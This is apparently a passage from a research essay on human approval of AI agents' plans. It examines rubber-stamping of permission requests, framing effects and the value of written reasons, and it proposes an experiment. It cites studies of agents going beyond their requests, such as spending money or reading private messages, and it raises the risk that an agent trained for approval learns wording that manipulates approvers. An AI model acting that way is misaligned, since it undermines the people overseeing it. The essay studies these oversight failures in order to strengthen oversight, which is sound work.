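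### Earlier and current work on relying on AI advice

Before agents became common, researchers studied when people rely too much on automated advice. *Think Before You Accept* builds on a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people used an AI system's advice more critically when they faced obstacles such as a delay before seeing it. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), people used an AI system's advice to try to spot fake reviews. Those who stood to lose more money used the advice more appropriately and were more likely to discount it when it was wrong. But having more at stake is different from having to explain a decision, and the wrong advice in that task, like the flawed suggestions, was wrong in a way people could detect.

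Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, predicted that when an algorithm has a high but imperfect accuracy rate, more accountable people would pay more attention to its mistakes because they think more critically. If so, accountability should reduce the effect of how accuracy is framed, though it might do so by making people too suspicious of a good system.

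Other researchers are studying how accountability affects people's use of AI advice, without focusing on framing. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed an experiment to test whether telling people early that they will be held accountable stops them from selectively following algorithmic advice that fits their stereotypes. A registered trial due to end in December 2027, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, varies accountability for an AI tool's errors in a demand-forecasting task.

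### How people approve agents' actions in practice

Requiring reasons will work only if approvers pay attention, and many do not. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

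A more revealing test used 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in a permission request, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with automated checks, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Even so, 5% is very low for clearly dangerous commands.

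Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections may only be requests for changes, but the rate suggests that people read plans more carefully than single actions. Requiring reasons for plans also takes less time. At the rate implied by Tao and colleagues' data, giving a reason for one plan would add 22 seconds to a session, whereas giving one for each of 100 permission requests would add 37 minutes.

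Some products already have a step where they could ask for reasons. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes Devin, a coding agent that asks for approval of its plan and then, separately, of its finished code. Devin also lets the approver attach comments or changes to a plan. But people will mostly use an optional comment box to object, since someone who is happy with a plan has little reason to write anything.

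Approvers' own accounts are more flattering. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skimmed them.
- 20.6% said they approved by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

In a question that allowed more than one answer, most respondents (76.6%) also said they checked more carefully when an agent was about to write or delete something or gain extra privileges. An organisation could similarly require reasons only for plans that are risky or hard to reverse.

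Sometimes even a careful approver doesn't have enough information to give a good reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. A user required to give a reason for approving that command would have to guess what it does.

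Extra steps do not always make people more cautious. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on every action approved 40% of these. Others first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and mostly chose to have the agent ask each time. When it asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far.

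The comparison is imperfect because people with rules saw only the actions that their rules referred to them, and Yan recruited some of these people later, without random assignment. But people with rules felt no less in control than the others. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Writing a reason could have a similar effect, especially since Sieck and Yates found that it makes people more confident.

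Approval is only one way to supervise an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. A record of reasons for accepting plans would not include those interruptions.

### Recovering 600 customer accounts

Suppose a software fault has damaged 600 customer accounts. An AI agent proposes two ways to recover them and asks an approver to choose. Restoring an old backup will certainly recover 200 accounts. Rebuilding all the accounts from transaction logs has a one-in-three chance of recovering all 600 and otherwise recovers none. Trying one rules out the other.

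| | Accounts restored | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | 200 accounts will be restored | 400 accounts will be lost |
| Rebuild | 1/3 chance of restoring all 600, 2/3 chance of restoring none | 1/3 chance of losing none, 2/3 chance of losing all 600 |
| Choice the wording favours | Backup | Rebuild |
| Reason an approver might record | "The backup guarantees that 200 customers get their accounts back. The rebuild would probably leave us with nothing." | "The backup means giving up on 400 customers. The rebuild is the only option that could save everyone." |

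Both reasons are true, relevant and clear, and either one would probably satisfy a manager who read it. But they support opposite decisions about the same 600 accounts, because each approver took the starting point from the wording, as people do in the disease problem.

One way to check a reason is to restate it in the opposite terms. "The backup guarantees that 200 of the 600 customers get their accounts back" becomes "the backup guarantees that 400 of the 600 customers lose their accounts". Both statements describe the same outcome, but the second doesn't sound like an argument for the backup. If a reason loses its force when restated, the original wording probably accounted for some of that force.

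Other reasons still hold when the wording changes. Suppose the company must pay a $90,000 penalty if it loses more than 500 accounts. The backup avoids the penalty, while the rebuild has a two-thirds chance of incurring it, for an average cost of $60,000. If all else is equal, this favours the backup under both wordings. Suppose instead that losing even one account requires a $90,000 outside audit. The backup then costs $90,000 for certain and the rebuild $60,000 on average, which favours the rebuild under both wordings. An approver who records facts like these gives a later reader something to check, but a request for "a reason" doesn't prompt anyone to look for them.

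Approving an AI plan also differs from the disease problem because the agent usually writes both the plan and its description. If a developer trains the agent to get more of its plans approved, it could learn to use whichever wording wins approval, even if nobody intended that. No study cited here tested this, but the possibility makes the approver's dependence on wording more worrying than if the wording were arbitrary.

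### What the requirement could look like

An approver who knows before reading the plan that they must give a reason can look for the missing 400 accounts as they read. Early notice is the sensible choice, given Tetlock's experiments on other biases. Software can do this by placing the instruction above the plan and the reason box before the approve button.

If only rejections need a reason, approving takes one click and rejecting takes about 22 seconds. That would encourage people to approve, which most of them already do too readily. Requiring reasons only for acceptance would encourage people to reject, and might be justified for dangerous plans. But neither requirement would necessarily make people's choices under the two wordings more similar. Tao and colleagues required reasons for both acceptance and rejection and found better decisions than with no reasons, but they did not test requiring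 reasons for only one.

The person who reads the approver's reason could be given a different wording of the plan. For example, the approver might read about restored accounts, while the head of customer support, who will read the reason, has a version about lost accounts. An obvious question for the head of support is then "What happens to the other 400?", and the approver can prepare for it if they know in advance that the reader has a different description. This takes a second person's time, so it makes most sense for a few expensive or irreversible plans.

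The approver could see the outcomes described in both frames, or restate them by completing a sentence such as "The backup will restore __ accounts and lose __". DeKay's complete descriptions cut the framing effect by more than half without requiring anyone to give a reason. For the backup, software can work out the missing number by subtracting 200 from 600. Plans with many kinds of outcome are harder to restate, and someone has to check that the two descriptions are equivalent.

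Some evidence supports combining a restatement with written reasons. Ličen and Slapničar (2022), in *Can process accountability mitigate myopic biases?*, asked 118 students to choose between smaller rewards that were immediate or certain and larger ones that were delayed or risky. The students then made the choices again and had to justify them in writing. Justification alone did not reduce their strong preference for immediate and certain rewards, and they tended to defend their earlier choices. It did reduce the preference among students who also saw how heavily they had discounted delayed or risky rewards the first time.

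This fits the idea that people need to see the bias before they can correct it. But students may also have inferred from the extra information which answers the researchers considered better. The information also described the students' own earlier choices, whereas a restatement describes the options. The experiment therefore supports the combination only indirectly.

**Reasons drafted by AI.** An organisation that finds the requirement tedious may let the agent draft the reason for the approver to edit. Courts face a similar problem, because most judges now edit opinions drafted by their clerks. Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, notes that judges sometimes abandon a decision because "it won't write", meaning they cannot produce an acceptable opinion to support it. Judges who edit a clerk's draft may lose some of this check on their decisions.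 Oldfather also cites a 2004 case in which a US appeals court criticised a judge for adopting an opinion written by one of the parties.

An agent that drafts the reasons for accepting its own plan is in much the same position as that party. It will probably reuse the plan's wording, and the approver can accept the reasons as quickly as the plan. Even if the approver edits the draft, the draft may influence what they think. Tao and colleagues cite research by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people who wrote with an opinionated AI model shifted their views towards the model's. It might be safer to have a separate model, which has not seen the agent's description, write the best case for each option from the numbers alone.

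Oldfather's review is also a warning against requiring reasons for every decision. He concludes that writing usually improves a decision or leaves it unchanged, but can make some decisions worse, mostly those about complex facts that depend on judgments people find hard to put into words. For example, an experienced engineer may sense that a rebuild will fail but be unable to explain why, and choose the rebuild anyway because the backup is harder to defend in writing.

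The table classifies each choice by the evidence that it makes decisions depend less on wording.

| Design choice | Evidence | Basis | Expected effect on dependence on wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before reading the plan, not after | Inferred | Experiments on other biases | Smaller, but probably not eliminated |
| Reasons for acceptance as well as rejection | Inferred | Tao and colleagues tested this for flawed AI suggestions, not for framing | Unclear; avoids making approval the easier option |
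| Reader who saw another wording | Untested | Theory, and observers' preference for choices that fit their own wording | Smaller, if the approver knows in advance |
| Outcomes restated in the opposite frame | Tested, but not with AI plans | DeKay's complete descriptions | Smaller, perhaps by half or more |
| Restatement combined with written reasons | Inferred | Ličen and Slapničar, on a different bias | Smaller; unclear whether the reasons add anything |
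| Reasons drafted by the agent | Untested | Similar problems with judges' opinions and AI-assisted writing | None, or larger |

### An experiment that would decide the matter

An organisation needs to know whether recorded reasons reduce the framing effect, and whether a restatement would achieve the same with less effort. An experiment could answer both questions by testing four approval procedures with each of the two wordings and assigning each participant to only one of the eight combinations.

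| Procedure | Plan worded as accounts restored | Plan worded as accounts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose only | 650 people | 650 people |
| Write a reason, then choose | 650 people | 650 people |
| See the outcomes in both frames, then choose | 650 people | 650 people |
| See both frames, write a reason, then choose | 650 people | 650 people |

Participants would learn about any writing requirement before they read the plan, and the agent would not recommend either option. The main result would be the difference in framing effect between participants who had to write reasons and those who did not, using the ordinary descriptions. By the formula given earlier, 650 people per cell is enough to detect a reduction of 11 points, half of an average framing effect. If the estimated reduction were zero, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −8 to +8 points, so the researchers could rule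 out that writing reasons halves the effect.

That adds up to 5,200 people, but the experiment could use fewer if each person judged several plans. If everyone judges four plans about different subjects, and the correlation between a person's choices on any two is 0.2, the number needed per cell falls to 650 × (1 + 3 × 0.2)/4 = 260. The total is then 2,080 people, slightly more than the 1,697 in DeKay's experiment. It would still be hard to find that many people who approve agents' plans at work, so researchers could start with the general public and repeat the most promising comparison with professionals.

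The researchers could also test whether the plan's wording affects the content of the written reasons and not just their vocabulary. They would replace words such as "restored" and "lost" in each reason with neutral ones, then show it to people who had not seen the plan and ask them to guess which wording the writer had read. If they guessed correctly much more than half the time, the wording would have affected the content. A success rate near 50% would not show that the choices were unaffected by framing, because Milch and colleagues found that groups' choices still differed between wordings even when their reasons had become more alike.

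It would be useful to add a fifth plan with a hidden mistake, such as a backup too old to contain some of the accounts. Writing reasons might help people notice the mistake, as it did in Tao and colleagues' experiment, but leave the framing effect unchanged. An organisation could then have a good case for requiring reasons, but it would still need a restatement or some other method to deal with the wording.

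If written reasons did reduce the framing effect, a follow-up should compare them with an equally long writing task unrelated to the plan. This would show whether the reduction came from giving reasons or just from spending more time. A second follow-up should run for weeks in a real workplace, since a procedure that works for four plans may stop working by the fiftieth.
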